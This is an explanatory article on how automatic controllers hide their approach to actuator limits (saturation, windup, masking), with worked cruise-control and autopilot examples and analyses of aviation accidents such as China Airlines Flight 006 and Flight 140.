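# How automated control systems show, or fail to show, that they have reached their limits

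## What it means for a controller to reach its limit

An automatic controller is a device or program that keeps a quantity near a chosen value by acting on a machine. A thermostat controls a room's temperature, an autopilot controls an aircraft's height and heading, and a chemical plant may run thousands of small controllers for its flows, levels and pressures. All of them act through physical parts that can move only so far. If a valve is fully open and more flow is still needed, its controller is in a *limit state*, meaning it can no longer increase its corrective action in the direction needed.

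Many such systems also have a *supervisor*, a person such as a pilot, plant operator or driver who watches the automation and has to step in when it cannot cope. Some controllers trigger a warning when they reach their limit. Others reach a *silent limit*, which has no dedicated indication, so the supervisor learns of it from its consequences.

### A car on a hill

Cruise control has all the parts of a control loop. The driver sets a target speed, say 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and a sensor measures the actual speed. The controller subtracts the actual speed from the target and uses the difference, which engineers call the error, to compute a throttle setting. The throttle is the actuator, the part that turns a command into a physical effect. The engine produces more or less power, the car's speed changes, the sensor measures the new speed, and the cycle repeats. The driver supervises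 this loop but is not part of it.

Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, a textbook, give a simple model of such a car, with the throttle *u* on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open):

$$\frac{d(v-20)}{dt} = -0.01\,(v-20) - 9.8\,\theta + 1.32\,(u-0.1687)$$

Here *v* is the speed in m/s and *θ* is the slope of the road in radians. Setting the left side and the speed difference to zero gives the throttle that holds 20 m/s on a given hill, *u* = 0.1687 + 7.42*θ*. A flat road needs a throttle of 0.17, a 4° hill 0.69 and a 6° hill 0.95. At about 6.4° the throttle is fully open. The speedometer returns to 20 m/s on all of these slopes, so the driver sees the same reading whether five-sixths of the throttle is in reserve or none is. Engineers call this masking.

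On a slightly steeper hill, at 7°, the modelled car settles at about 10 m/s with the throttle wide open, half the speed the driver chose. A linear model is unreliable that far from 20 m/s, and a real car would change gear, but the general pattern is right. The car has no lasting loss of speed until the throttle reaches its limit, and just beyond that point a small increase in slope causes a large loss. The loss takes a while to show because speed in this model responds over roughly 100 seconds.

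### Saturation

What happens to the throttle on the 7° hill is *saturation*: the commanded action exceeds what the actuator can deliver, so the actuator stays at its maximum. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, write it for each actuator of an aircraft as

$$u = u_{\max}\cdot \mathrm{sat}\!\left(\frac{u_c}{u_{\max}}\right)$$

where *u_c* is the commanded action, *u* the delivered action and *u_max* the physical limit. The function sat leaves any number between −1 and 1 as it is, and replaces anything larger by 1 and anything smaller by −1. Take a car whose front wheels can turn 30° either way, a figure from the University of Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup*, a set of lecture notes. A command of 20° gives 20/30, which is inside the range, and the wheels turn 20°. A command of 45° gives 1.5, sat cuts this to 1, and the wheels turn 30°.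 The missing 15° is the gap between *u_c* and *u*. (The formula assumes equal limits on both sides. A throttle that runs from 0 to 1 needs a separate lower and upper bound, but nothing else changes.)

Any other command above the limit, such as 90°, would also have turned the wheels 30°. This is why Åström and Murray describe the feedback loop as broken during saturation. The sensor still measures and the controller still computes, but the result no longer changes what the machine does.

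An actuator saturates in one direction. A car at full throttle can still slow down, but it can't produce more power. Saturation also applies to each actuator separately, so an aircraft can run out of pitch control while its roll control still has plenty of range.

### Windup

Saturation is more complicated when a controller reacts to past errors as well as the present one. A controller that reacts only to the present error makes its command proportional to that error, and it always leaves some error behind, since with no error there would be no corrective command. In one of Åström and Murray's examples, a proportional gain of 1 leaves half of the requested change undone, and a gain of 5 still leaves 17%. The usual solution is an integral term, which adds up the error over time and multiplies the sum by a constant, the integral gain. The sum and the command keep changing as long as any error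 remains, so the loop can settle only where the error is zero.

That argument assumes that the loop can reach a steady state. On a hill too steep for the engine, the car settles below the target speed, so the error never disappears and the integral term keeps growing even though the throttle is already fully open. This build-up is called *windup*, and it causes problems later, when the controller should reduce the throttle.

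Suppose the integral gain is 0.1 and the car runs 2 m/s too slow for 30 seconds. The integral term adds 0.1 × 2 × 30 = 6 units to the command. The throttle's whole range is 1 unit, so the controller is commanding roughly six times full throttle. Then the road levels out and the car speeds up past its set speed. If it runs 2 m/s too fast, the integral term takes another 30 seconds to lose those 6 units. The controller's proportional term helps a little. With a proportional gain of 0.5, and a flat road before the hill, the throttle would start to close after about 21 of those 30 seconds, but until then it would stay wide open while the car was above its set speed.

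Åström and Murray show a milder version in a simulation on a 6° hill. Holding 20 m/s there takes slightly less than full throttle, but the car loses speed at the foot of the hill, and the controller commands more than the engine can deliver to regain it. The hill begins at 5 seconds, and the car is back at its set speed at 25 seconds. It then overshoots by a wide margin because the throttle is still saturated, and does not settle until 40 seconds.

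Windup can occur in any controller with an integral term, and nearly all industrial controllers have one. The same textbook cites a survey of controllers on more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, which found that 98.1% had an integral term.

Engineers therefore add *anti-windup*, which either feeds the difference between the commanded and delivered action back into the integral term or stops the integration while the command is at the limit. The command then stays close to the limit, and the actuator leaves the limit as soon as the error changes sign.

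In the hill simulation this removes the large overshoot. It does not fix the slower response during saturation, which the University of Illinois notes attribute to the actuator's physical limit. It also does not help the supervisor notice that limit. The feedback version uses a signal that is zero in normal operation and nonzero exactly when the actuator saturates, so the controller already contains a limit indicator. But the scheme sends this signal to the integrator, not to a display. If anything, the driver is slightly worse off, because the overshoot was at least noticeable.

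### Authority, trim and speed: the case of an aircraft

Most of the accident record on silent limits comes from aircraft, which are more complicated than a throttle with one range and one stop. The pilot or autopilot raises and lowers the nose with the *elevator*, a hinged surface at the back of the tailplane that moves quickly and makes moment-to-moment corrections. On most large aircraft, a motorized jackscrew can also change the angle of the *horizontal stabilizer*, the fixed-looking part in front of the elevator, according to a textbook excerpt from the parts retailer Aircraft Spruce. This movement is used for *trim*, a slow, sustained adjustment that carries a steady load. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, defines an adjustable stabilizer by this purpose, which is to let the airplane fly hands-off at any given airspeed.

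The elevator and the stabilizer both control an aircraft's pitch. Suppose the aircraft needs a constant nose-up push, and the elevator supplies it by standing an illustrative 5° away from neutral. The stabilizer then moves slowly until it provides the push itself, and the elevator returns to neutral, with its full range free in both directions for the next gust. If the stabilizer sticks or reaches the end of its own travel, the elevator has to keep holding the 5° and take any further load on top of it. A trim system that moves too slowly has the same effect for a while. In its guidance for certifying autopilots, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the FAA therefore asks that automatic pitch trim run fast enough to prevent excessive deflections of the control surfaces or a shortage of control authority.

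*Rate limiting* is saturation of speed, in which the actuator cannot move as fast as its command changes. It can happen even when the actuator is far from its stop. The University of Illinois notes give 130° per second as a possible rate limit for an aileron, the surface on the wing that rolls the aircraft. If the command jumps by 20° and the controller needs the movement within a tenth of a second, the aileron covers 13° in that time and arrives about 0.05 seconds late. Even this short delay can cause overshoot and oscillation, because a controller tuned for an actuator without the delay will respond to the lag as if it were a new error.

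*Control authority* is the range of action a controller may use, and it can be smaller than the range the machine physically has. An autopilot usually moves the controls through its own servo motors, which designers keep weak enough for a pilot to overpower. The FAA lists the servo, its clutch setting and the friction in the controls among the things that determine an autopilot's authority. The clutch slips above a certain force, so when the air pushes back on the elevator hard enough, the autopilot cannot move it any further, even if the elevator could travel another 10° and a pilot could move it there by pulling on the column. The autopilot saturates at its own limit, which replaces *u_max* in the saturation formula.

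The same deflection of the surface also doesn't always have the same effect. The force on an elevator grows with the square of the airspeed, so at 70% of the speed the same deflection produces about half the force. Ice and damage also reduce the effect, which Eraslan and colleagues represent by multiplying the delivered action by an effectiveness factor between 0 and 1. At a factor of 0.5, the controller has to move the surface twice as far for the same correction, so at full deflection it can make only half the correction it could before.

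The FAA's *Control Systems—General* (2024) concludes that the limit that matters in practice is the limit of control authority for a given flight condition and configuration (the setting of flaps, landing gear and so on), which is not necessarily the end of any surface's travel. A pilot who could see only the elevator angle would still not know how much control was left. This makes the distance to the limit, called the *control margin*, harder to measure and display.

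### Neighbouring conditions

Several other conditions in an automatic system can look like a limit state to the supervisor, or occur together with one. They need to be distinguished carefully because they call for different responses.

In theory, an actuator failure is the easiest to distinguish from saturation. A saturated actuator is healthy and doing all it was built to do. The FAA reserves the word failure for a part that no longer functions as intended, such as a *jam*, in which a surface is fixed in one position, or a *runaway*, in which it moves without a command. One test is to reduce the command until it is back within range. A saturated actuator will then follow it, while a jammed one will stay where it is. *Restricted control*, the FAA's term for an intermediate case, is a failure that reduces how far a surface can deflect, such as a foreign object in the mechanism. The surface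 still obeys commands up to this lower limit, so a controller may saturate under a load that it would normally carry with ease.

A *mode* is a named setting of an automatic system that determines its goal and the rules it follows to reach it. Cruise control has a simple pair of modes, on and off. An autopilot has many, such as holding a heading or capturing an altitude, and US law (*14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*) requires a means of indicating the current mode and any transitions between modes. A controller can reach a limit state without changing mode. An autopilot that is using its last degree of elevator to hold altitude is still in altitude hold, and the pilots' display still correctly shows that mode. Modes also change often while every actuator is near the middle of its range.

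*Envelope protection* is harder to distinguish from saturation, because it too stops a controller from going further. Unlike saturation, it is a deliberate restriction that keeps the machine within safe states. Designers choose limits such as a lowest and highest speed or a steepest angle of bank, and the system blocks commands that would take the aircraft beyond them. These limits apply to the state of the aircraft, so the actuator may have plenty of travel left when the protection acts. An aircraft can also meet both limits at once. If ice or a failed engine has used up the elevator's authority, the protection function may call for a movement that the elevator cannot deliver, and the system then cannot enforce the safe limit.

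In *automatic disconnection*, the autopilot switches itself off and hands control to the pilots. Eraslan and colleagues describe this as the current approach, with autopilots disengaging when they become ineffective. The disconnection comes after the limit is reached, sometimes long after, and it may not come at all. People easily treat it as the moment the limit was reached because that is when they notice. The FAA refers to cases in which an autopilot was engaged, working normally and controlling up to the limit of its authority for an extended period while the crew was unaware of the danger.

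The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation* (2022), the text of an interim policy the agency first proposed in 1999, describes ice building up on an aircraft under autopilot and reducing control authority too gradually for the crew to feel. The autopilot compensates until it has exhausted its authority, and only then disconnects. The pilots suddenly have to fly an aircraft that is out of trim, close to a stall and aerodynamically much worse than when they last flew it by hand. A warning triggered by the disconnection would be accurate but would come too late for them to prepare.

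### When the sensor saturates

Sensors also have limited ranges, which the discussion so far has ignored. When a sensor saturates, its reading stays at the maximum while the real value continues to rise. The arithmetic is the same as for an actuator, with the measured quantity in place of the command.

If a loop meant to hold pressure at 8 bar has a gauge that reads only up to 10, the gauge will still read 10 when the real pressure climbs to 14. The controller then computes an error of 2 bar instead of 6, so its proportional response is a third of what it should be. The relief valve may be only half open at this point, with plenty of capacity left to lower the pressure. In the example of the car on the steep hill, by contrast, the controller had the right error but could do nothing more to correct it.

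A saturated sensor is also harder for a supervisor to notice than a saturated actuator. When the actuator saturates, the speedometer keeps falling, so a driver who looks at it can see that something is wrong. When the sensor saturates, the display shows the same steady, plausible number that the controller is using. The FAA includes frozen or erroneous values among the signal faults that designers of electronic flight controls must consider, but a sensor at the top of its range may be working correctly. An operator might suspect a steady reading of 10 bar if they know the gauge ends there, but otherwise it looks like a somewhat high pressure that has stopped rising.

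## Why a controller that works well hides its approach to the limit

Researchers who study automation have built a general argument on cases of masking like the cruise control on the hill. Supervisors watch the quantity being controlled, but a good controller keeps that quantity steady, so while the controller succeeds, the quantity reveals almost nothing about how hard it is working. Once the controller has no more effort to add, the quantity starts to change rapidly.

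These are separate claims, and any of them can fail in a particular case.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) asked what work remains for people once a controller has taken over the routine part. She observed that operators who control a plant by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, but may be poor at noticing it in others. A driver who holds 20 m/s with her own foot knows how far down the pedal is, but on cruise control she would have to keep looking it up. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

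People buy a controller to keep a result steady, but Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. It counteracts the changes the failure causes, so "trends do not become apparent until they are beyond control". She concluded that the automatic equipment should itself monitor the variables for unusual movements, and that automatic systems should fail obviously. People tend to get worse at a task gradually, which engineers often count as an advantage over machines, but Bainbridge did not want computers to copy this because a gradual decline is harder for a supervisor to spot.

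*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), written for a Royal Society meeting and published in 1990, applies the argument to the cockpit. Norman blames poor feedback to the crew, not automation itself. When devices compensate for a problem "silently and efficiently", the crew falls out of the loop and can't respond properly once the compensation fails. Norman says designers leave the feedback out because the automation doesn't need it. A designer asked to build a device that holds a heading has finished once it does so. The anti-windup scheme described earlier fits this explanation, since its saturation signal reaches no display.

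David Woods calls the collapse at the end *decompensation*. In the book chapter *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat define it as a system exhausting its capacity to adapt as disturbances or challenges cascade. This can happen without any part breaking. Some of the chapter's examples come from urban firefighting, where one can imagine a brigade that has every fire under control but no crew left to answer the next call.

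A fast collapse is hard for a supervisor who has only been watching to handle. Bainbridge describes operators who come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they take over manual control, because they need that long to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who has to take over at once must make decisions with minimal information. That person may also be out of practice, and may make corrections that are too large or too late and set the process oscillating.

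### A heading that stays put for 100 seconds

A small example shows how complete the masking can be. An autopilot holds a heading while something pushes the aircraft off it a little harder every second. Let *x* be the deviation from the chosen heading in degrees, *u* the autopilot's corrective turn rate and *d* the turn rate that the disturbance produces in the other direction, both in degrees per second:

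$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u - d, \qquad d = 0.01\,t$$

The autopilot has a proportional gain of 0.6 and an integral gain of 0.1, and its authority is 1 degree per second:

$$u = -0.6\,x - 0.1\int x\,dt, \qquad |u| \le 1$$

If the deviation is to stay constant, *u* has to equal *d*, so it has to grow by 0.01 every second. With a constant deviation only the integral term grows, at a rate of 0.1 times the deviation. The deviation must therefore settle at 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 degrees, and it gets there within about 15 seconds. (The formula gives a negative *x*, which only means that the nose is off to the side the disturbance pushes it. The sizes are what matter here.)

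At 100 seconds the disturbance *d* reaches 1 degree per second and the autopilot saturates. From then on *u* stays at 1 while *d* keeps growing, so the aircraft turns off course at a rate that increases by 0.01 degrees per second every second. *T* seconds after saturation, it has deviated by a further 0.005*T*² degrees.

| Time | Effort, share of authority | Heading deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 s | 25% | 0.1° |
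| 50 s | 50% | 0.1° |
| 100 s | 100% | 0.1° |
| 110 s | 100% | 0.6° |
| 120 s | 100% | 2.1° |
| 160 s | 100% | 18.1° |

A supervisor with only a heading display would see no difference between the aircraft at 25 seconds and at 100 seconds. An alarm on the heading would not help much, because one set to 1 degree of deviation would sound about 13 seconds after the autopilot had run out of authority.

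Without the integral term, the autopilot would hold the heading less accurately but give more warning before it saturates. Its effort would be 0.6 times the deviation, so the deviation would show how hard it was working. The heading would be off by about 0.8° at half effort and 1.7° at full effort, and the same 1° alarm would sound roughly 40 seconds before saturation. Better tuning reduces the warning. Doubling the integral gain to 0.2 halves the steady deviation to 0.05°, but the autopilot still saturates at 100 seconds because tuning doesn't increase the maximum effort available.

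The example depends on the disturbance growing slowly. If a disturbance of 0.5 degrees per second arrived all at once, the heading would swing off by about 0.6° before the integral term caught up. That is six times the deviation that the slow disturbance causes at the same control effort, and a supervisor would have some chance of noticing it. The speed of the collapse also depends on what the disturbance does after the controller reaches its limit. If it levelled off at 1.1 degrees per second, the aircraft would drift by 6° a minute, which leaves time to act. If it stopped growing at exactly 1 degree per second, the heading would stay where it was, but the controller would have no reserve.

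### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles, was cruising at 41,000 feet about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco. The main account of what followed is the *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. It includes flight-recorder data for the position of the control wheel, so readers can compare how far the autopilot turned the wheel with how the aircraft responded.

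The autopilot was flying, and a connected system held the altitude and adjusted the throttles to hold the speed. In light turbulence, that system pulled the throttles back and then advanced them again. Three engines responded, but the fourth, the outer one on the right wing, stuck at low thrust at about 10:11:10 and flamed out about a minute and a half later.

With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft's nose swings to the right and the right wing drops. The efficient correction is the rudder, the hinged surface on the fin that swings the nose left or right, but the 747's autopilot could not use it. The autopilot controlled roll with the ailerons and the spoilers (panels on top of the wing that reduce lift), and only up to the equivalent of about 22° of control wheel. A pilot could turn the wheel well beyond the autopilot's control authority, and the recorder later captured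 deflections of 59° to the right and 57° to the left.

The autopilot therefore held the left wing down. The NTSB explains that this made the aircraft slip sideways, which added drag and made it lose speed faster. The lower speed also weakened the correction, since the force from a given deflection falls by about a fifth as speed drops from 251 to 225 knots.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
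| 10:11:05, before the engine trouble | centred | level |
| 10:12:30, engine stuck at low thrust | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10, after the flame-out | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43, autopilot at its limit | 22.9° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50, captain disconnects the autopilot | 20° left | 64° right |

In the 73 seconds before the limit, the autopilot went from using less than a third of its authority to using all of it, while the bank changed by about 1°. In the 67 seconds after the limit, the bank changed by about 67°, mostly in the last 17 seconds. The first half of the record looks very much like the heading example, but the second half is worse because speed and roll control were falling together.

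The captain's instruments showed little sign of trouble before the limit. His attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank against an artificial horizon, showed level wings or a very slight left bank. The heading changed by about 4° in nearly three minutes, which the NTSB calls almost imperceptible. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign in the cockpit of the worsening situation was the control wheel slowly turning left. The captain did not have his hands on it, and it was outside his regular instrument scan.

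The captain did watch the airspeed. The three remaining engines were near their cruise limit, and the aircraft was above 37,000 feet, its long-range cruising altitude with one engine out, so it could not hold both speed and altitude. The system that held the speed was therefore also running out of thrust, but the captain could see the airspeed falling and reacted to it. At about 10:14:30 he switched off the altitude hold and turned a knob to make the autopilot lower the nose. The speed kept falling, so at 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster by hand. Nothing in his account suggests that he disconnected it because of the bank, and the autopilot never disconnected itself.

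The wheel returned to centre within three or four seconds, which removed the correction that had been slowing the roll. The captain had applied no rudder. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived, losing 10,310 feet in 33 seconds, with its nose as much as 68° below the horizon. In the clouds, the pilots saw their attitude indicators spin and believed the instruments had failed. The NTSB concluded that the instruments had worked and that the pilots were disoriented. After the aircraft came out of the clouds, the captain regained control at about 9,500 feet and landed at San Francisco. Parts of the horizontal stabilizer and the elevators had broken off. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

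### Monitoring or feedback

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly. It listed his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The case for this finding is strong. The captain knew that an engine had lost thrust, and he had practised engine failures on 11 simulator flights in his initial training. Boeing's training manual told pilots who lost thrust on an engine with the autopilot engaged to add thrust, trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, disengage the autopilot and finish trimming by hand. A pilot who did this would not need to notice that the autopilot was close to its limit, because the rudder would take over the load. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights that month, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude and continued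 the flight.

There was also enough time, since the aircraft did not go out of control until more than three minutes after the engine lost thrust. For the last 52 seconds before the disconnection, the aircraft was banking more and more steeply to the right, and the attitude indicator, directly beside the airspeed indicator, showed it. Masking cannot explain why the captain missed this, because the controlled result was by then visibly wrong. The NTSB's explanation is that his attention had narrowed to the airspeed.

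Fatigue is another possible explanation. The accident happened at 2:14 in the morning Taipei time, four to five hours after the captain normally went to sleep. The NTSB concluded that his actions did not support this explanation, because he had been alert to the engine problem throughout. Albright, a pilot, is less sure in his commentary on the accident (2015). He points out that the captain had crossed eighteen time zones on six flights in six days, and finds it hard to believe that two experienced pilots would miss so much without fatigue.

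Norman uses the same accident as evidence of a design problem. He imagines the captain handing control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. As the engine lost power, the first officer would have had to hold the wheel further and further to the left, and would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The captain would then have learned of the growing effort without having to look for it. The autopilot made the same corrections without alerting the captain to them.

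This explains why no one in the cockpit noticed the drift towards the limit, which the NTSB's reading leaves open. The captain had more than 15,000 flying hours, and the first officer, whose monitoring the NTSB found timely, had warned him about the airspeed. Until 10:13:43 neither of them could have seen the danger on the attitude indicator, however carefully they watched it. The NTSB agrees with Norman about the mechanism. It wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, and then treated this as a reason why the captain should have relied on the autopilot less. The NTSB made no new recommendations in its report, although it referred to an earlier one on crew coordination training.

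Norman's account has weaknesses too. The crew of Flight 006 knew about the engine problem, but not how much roll control the autopilot had already used to compensate for it. Norman groups the flight with cases in which the crew was unaware of the developing problem, and writes that its crew had too little time to find the cause once the autopilot reached its limit.

A human at the controls does not always give feedback, though Norman's thought experiment assumes a talkative first officer. His paper also describes a commuter aircraft that crashed in 1979 on approach to an airport on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated at the controls. The first officer made most of the required callouts and got no reply, but he was not alarmed because this captain rarely replied to anyone. Norman also cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated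 during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognize and correct the problem. Norman takes this as proof that lack of feedback can cause an accident without any automation.

Masking explains the part of the flight before the limit was reached, and the captain's narrowed attention explains most of the minute after it. The NTSB's reading is probably the more important one for this flight, because the engine failure was evident to the crew and a known procedure would have dealt with it. Other disturbances, such as ice on the wings, may not be evident, and then the crew has no reason to start a procedure. Norman's reading matters more in those cases.

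### The wheel was in plain view

The limit was arguably not hidden, because the 747's autopilot moved the pilots' own control wheel, so both pilots could see how much control it was applying the whole time. Boeing's procedure even uses the wheel as its reference. Norman concedes that, in theory, the crew could have noticed the problem quite early from the wheel's position.

His answer is that information can be available without anyone attending to it, and his best evidence is a captain's 1987 report to NASA's voluntary safety reporting system. On a three-engine aircraft at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the number 3 tank was losing fuel although all the engines were drawing from number 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, and only then noticed that the wheel was "cocked to the right". He had the first officer disconnect the autopilot, which had been holding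 the aircraft level, and the aircraft started to roll. It was leaking fuel badly and about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The three crew members had sat near the slowly turning wheel without remarking on it until a fuel gauge reading made them suspicious.

While writing the paper, Norman took part in a rerun of this incident in a Boeing 727 simulator at NASA. The second officer missed the wheel again, although he had read the report of the original incident. This was an informal trial with a single crew, and Norman planned a proper experiment to follow it. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a warning in training would be enough. The crew's normal duties drew their attention elsewhere, and they concluded afterwards that the wheel had not been a very noticeable cue.

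The wheel showed how much control the autopilot was applying but not how much it had left, so even a pilot who looked at it would have had to remember the autopilot's limit. On Flight 006 the autopilot reached that limit at 22.9° of wheel deflection, less than two-fifths of the deflection the captain himself reached about a minute later. A wheel at 22.9° would have suggested that the autopilot had plenty of control in reserve, when it had none.

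Norman thought any competent programmer could write a monitor for increasing wheel deflection. On Flight 006, an alert at 20° of wheel would have come at about 10:13:10, half a minute before the limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. It is uncertain whether he would have acted on it, since he later missed the attitude indicator. Norman worried more that the next accident would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly, for which nobody had written a monitor. He wanted equipment that could detect in general when it was compensating more than usual and report it the way a colleague would, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it.

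## Trim and autopilot limits in five aircraft events

Between 1994 and 2022, five crews reached the limits of trim or autopilot, and the causes were as varied as Norman had feared: a go-around selected by mistake, ice, blocked sensors, a sticking thrust lever and an automatic trim function that had switched itself off. The amount of warning the crews got also varied widely.

### Limits without a signal

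On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, was approaching Nagoya in Japan with the first officer flying by hand. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, he triggered the go-around lever by mistake at about 1,070 feet. The lever selects go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing, so the engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain told him to correct this, and he pushed the control wheel forward. Thirteen seconds after he triggered the lever, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The commission could not determine which pilot did so, but thought the crew may have wanted help getting back to the descent path. But the autopilots were in go-around mode and commanded a climb.

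In most modes, a push of more than 15 kg on this aircraft's wheel would have switched the autopilot off. In go-around mode the push only took the elevator away from the autopilot, which kept control of the stabilizer and moved it nose-up to get the climb it was commanding. The elevator and stabilizer then worked against each other:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Height | Stabilizer, nose-up | Elevator, nose-down |
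|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:14:18 | autopilots engaged | 1,040 ft | 5.3° | 3.5° |
| about 11:14:36 | stabilizer at its limit | 880 ft | 12.3° | 8.5° |
| 11:14:49 | autopilots disconnected | 700 ft | 12.3° | not given |
| 11:14:57 | automatic thrust increase | 570 ft | 12.3° | 9.9° |
| 11:15:03 | captain takes over | about 510 ft | 12.3° | close to its limit |
| 11:15:45 | impact | | 7.4° | |

The elevators are attached to the stabilizer, which has about three times their area and would eventually overpower them. At first, though, the first officer's push cancelled the stabilizer's effect, and the aircraft flew level and then descended roughly as he wanted. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a summary of the accident, describes his push as masking the out-of-trim condition. It hid what the autopilot was doing from both him and the captain, whereas on Flight 006 the autopilot itself had hidden a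 disturbance from the pilots.

The first officer, who was flying, felt the wheel resist strongly. He pressed the trim switch three times to relieve the force, but the switch does nothing while the autopilot is on. After disconnecting the autopilots he reported, "Sir, I still cannot push it down, yeah". The captain could not feel the force until he took the wheel, 27 seconds after the stabilizer had reached its limit. By then a stall protection function had increased the thrust, which raises the nose on an aircraft with engines under the wings. The captain gave up the landing and added more thrust. The nose rose to 53°, the aircraft stalled at about 1,730 feet, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

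With the autopilots off, the trim switch worked again, and the crew had 22 seconds to correct the trim before the captain called for the go-around. The autopilot had moved the stabilizer by 7° in about 18 seconds. If the switch moved it at a similar rate, one long press would have undone most of that in the time available. Nobody moved the stabilizer during that time, and afterwards the captain trimmed only intermittently. The commission concluded that he did not know where the stabilizer was.

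The pilot could have checked the stabilizer's position on two indicators on the centre pedestal, or seen it moving from two trim wheels with white strips that turned whenever it did. All of these were outside the view of a pilot looking ahead at the runway, and the cockpit was dark. The A300 also had a sound for stabilizer movement, called the whooler, but it was silent whenever the autopilot was flying.

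Airbus originally designed the whooler to sound in automatic flight as well. During certification, the British aviation authority complained that it sounded too much during automatic landings and asked Airbus to reduce this. Airbus removed the sound from all flight under autopilot. A nuisance alert (a correct alert that calls for no action) thus led to a silent limit in a different part of the flight. The commission believed that a continuous sound would have made the crew notice the change or suspect the automatic system, which seems likely, though not certain. The pilots already had evidence that something was opposing them, in the heavy wheel and in the mode display, which the captain read out twice, but nothing pointed them to the stabilizer.

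On 9 January 1997, Comair Flight 3272, a twin-propeller Embraer EMB-120, was approaching Detroit on autopilot at 4,000 feet and slowing to 150 knots. The NTSB found in its 1998 report that a thin, rough layer of ice had built up on the aircraft. The autopilot began a left turn, and the bank became steeper than it had commanded. The autopilot then turned the control wheels to the right to stop the roll, but the ice had made this correction too weak. At a bank of about 45°, the autopilot disconnected, as designed, and the stall warning came at nearly the same moment. These were the first alerts. The disconnection also released the correction that had been slowing the roll, and the aircraft rolled past the vertical within seconds. All 29 people on board died.

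The sequence is similar to the one in the FAA's interim policy on autopilots and ice, and it leaves even less time than the crew of Flight 006 had at 41,000 feet. An alert that sounds only when the autopilot disconnects might just be useful at that height, but it isn't useful at 4,000 feet.

Uneven thrust, which caused the trouble on Flight 006, also developed on Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, a Boeing 737-500, as it climbed out of Jakarta on 9 January 2021. The autothrottle, the system that moves the thrust levers, was reducing power. The final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, found that the right lever did not move because of friction or binding in its mechanism. The autothrottle pulled the left lever back further to compensate, and the autopilot held the wheel to the right against the growing imbalance. A monitor should have switched the autothrottle off once the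 thrust became too uneven, but it acted late.

Near 10,900 feet the correction was no longer enough, and the aircraft rolled more than 45° to the left. The autopilot disconnected, and the recording ended about 25 seconds later. All 62 people on board died. The KNKT thought the pilots may have taken the wheel's position to mean that the aircraft was turning right, as they expected. Norman regarded the wheel as a cue that crews might overlook, but if the KNKT was right, these pilots noticed it and misread it. A wheel held to the right looks the same whether the autopilot is turning the aircraft right or stopping it from rolling left.

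### A message to trim by hand

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 leased by XL Airways Germany was on a check flight off Perpignan, in southern France, before its return to Air New Zealand. The crew of Flight 888T slowed down at about 3,000 feet to trigger the aircraft's low-speed protections and see them work. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, found that water had frozen in two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow. Those two sensors stayed at a plausible value, and the protections did not act. As the speed fell, the automatic trim moved the stabilizer further nose-up to hold the aircraft level, until the stabilizer was close to the limit of its travel.

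The stall warning sounded at 99 knots. The crew applied full thrust, which pushed the nose up as it had at Nagoya. The flight computers then switched to a simpler set of control rules in which the automatic trim no longer works. The pilots' displays showed "USE MAN PITCH TRIM", but nobody touched the trim wheel. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and hit the sea about a minute after the stall warning, and all seven people on board died.

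This message gave the right instruction, but it did not give the stabilizer's position, the direction in which to trim or the result of leaving it alone. On an A320 the computers normally do the trimming in flight, so pilots have little practice trimming manually, and the message would look much the same to them if the stabilizer were near neutral, where a minute's delay would hardly matter. It also appeared in the middle of a stall recovery, when the crew had several more obvious things to attend to. The accident is therefore weak evidence against messages in general, but better evidence against messages that report the loss of a function without the state that function left the machine in.

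### Two messages before an upset

Bombardier's Challenger 300, a business jet, has something like the monitor Norman asked for. When its autopilot can no longer move the stabilizer, the caution "AP STAB TRIM FAIL" appears. The autopilot stays on and holds the load using only the elevator. If that load passes a set threshold, a second caution appears, either "AP HOLDING NOSE DOWN" or "AP HOLDING NOSE UP". The aircraft estimates the load from the voltage of the motor that holds the elevator, so this caution responds to the autopilot's control effort.

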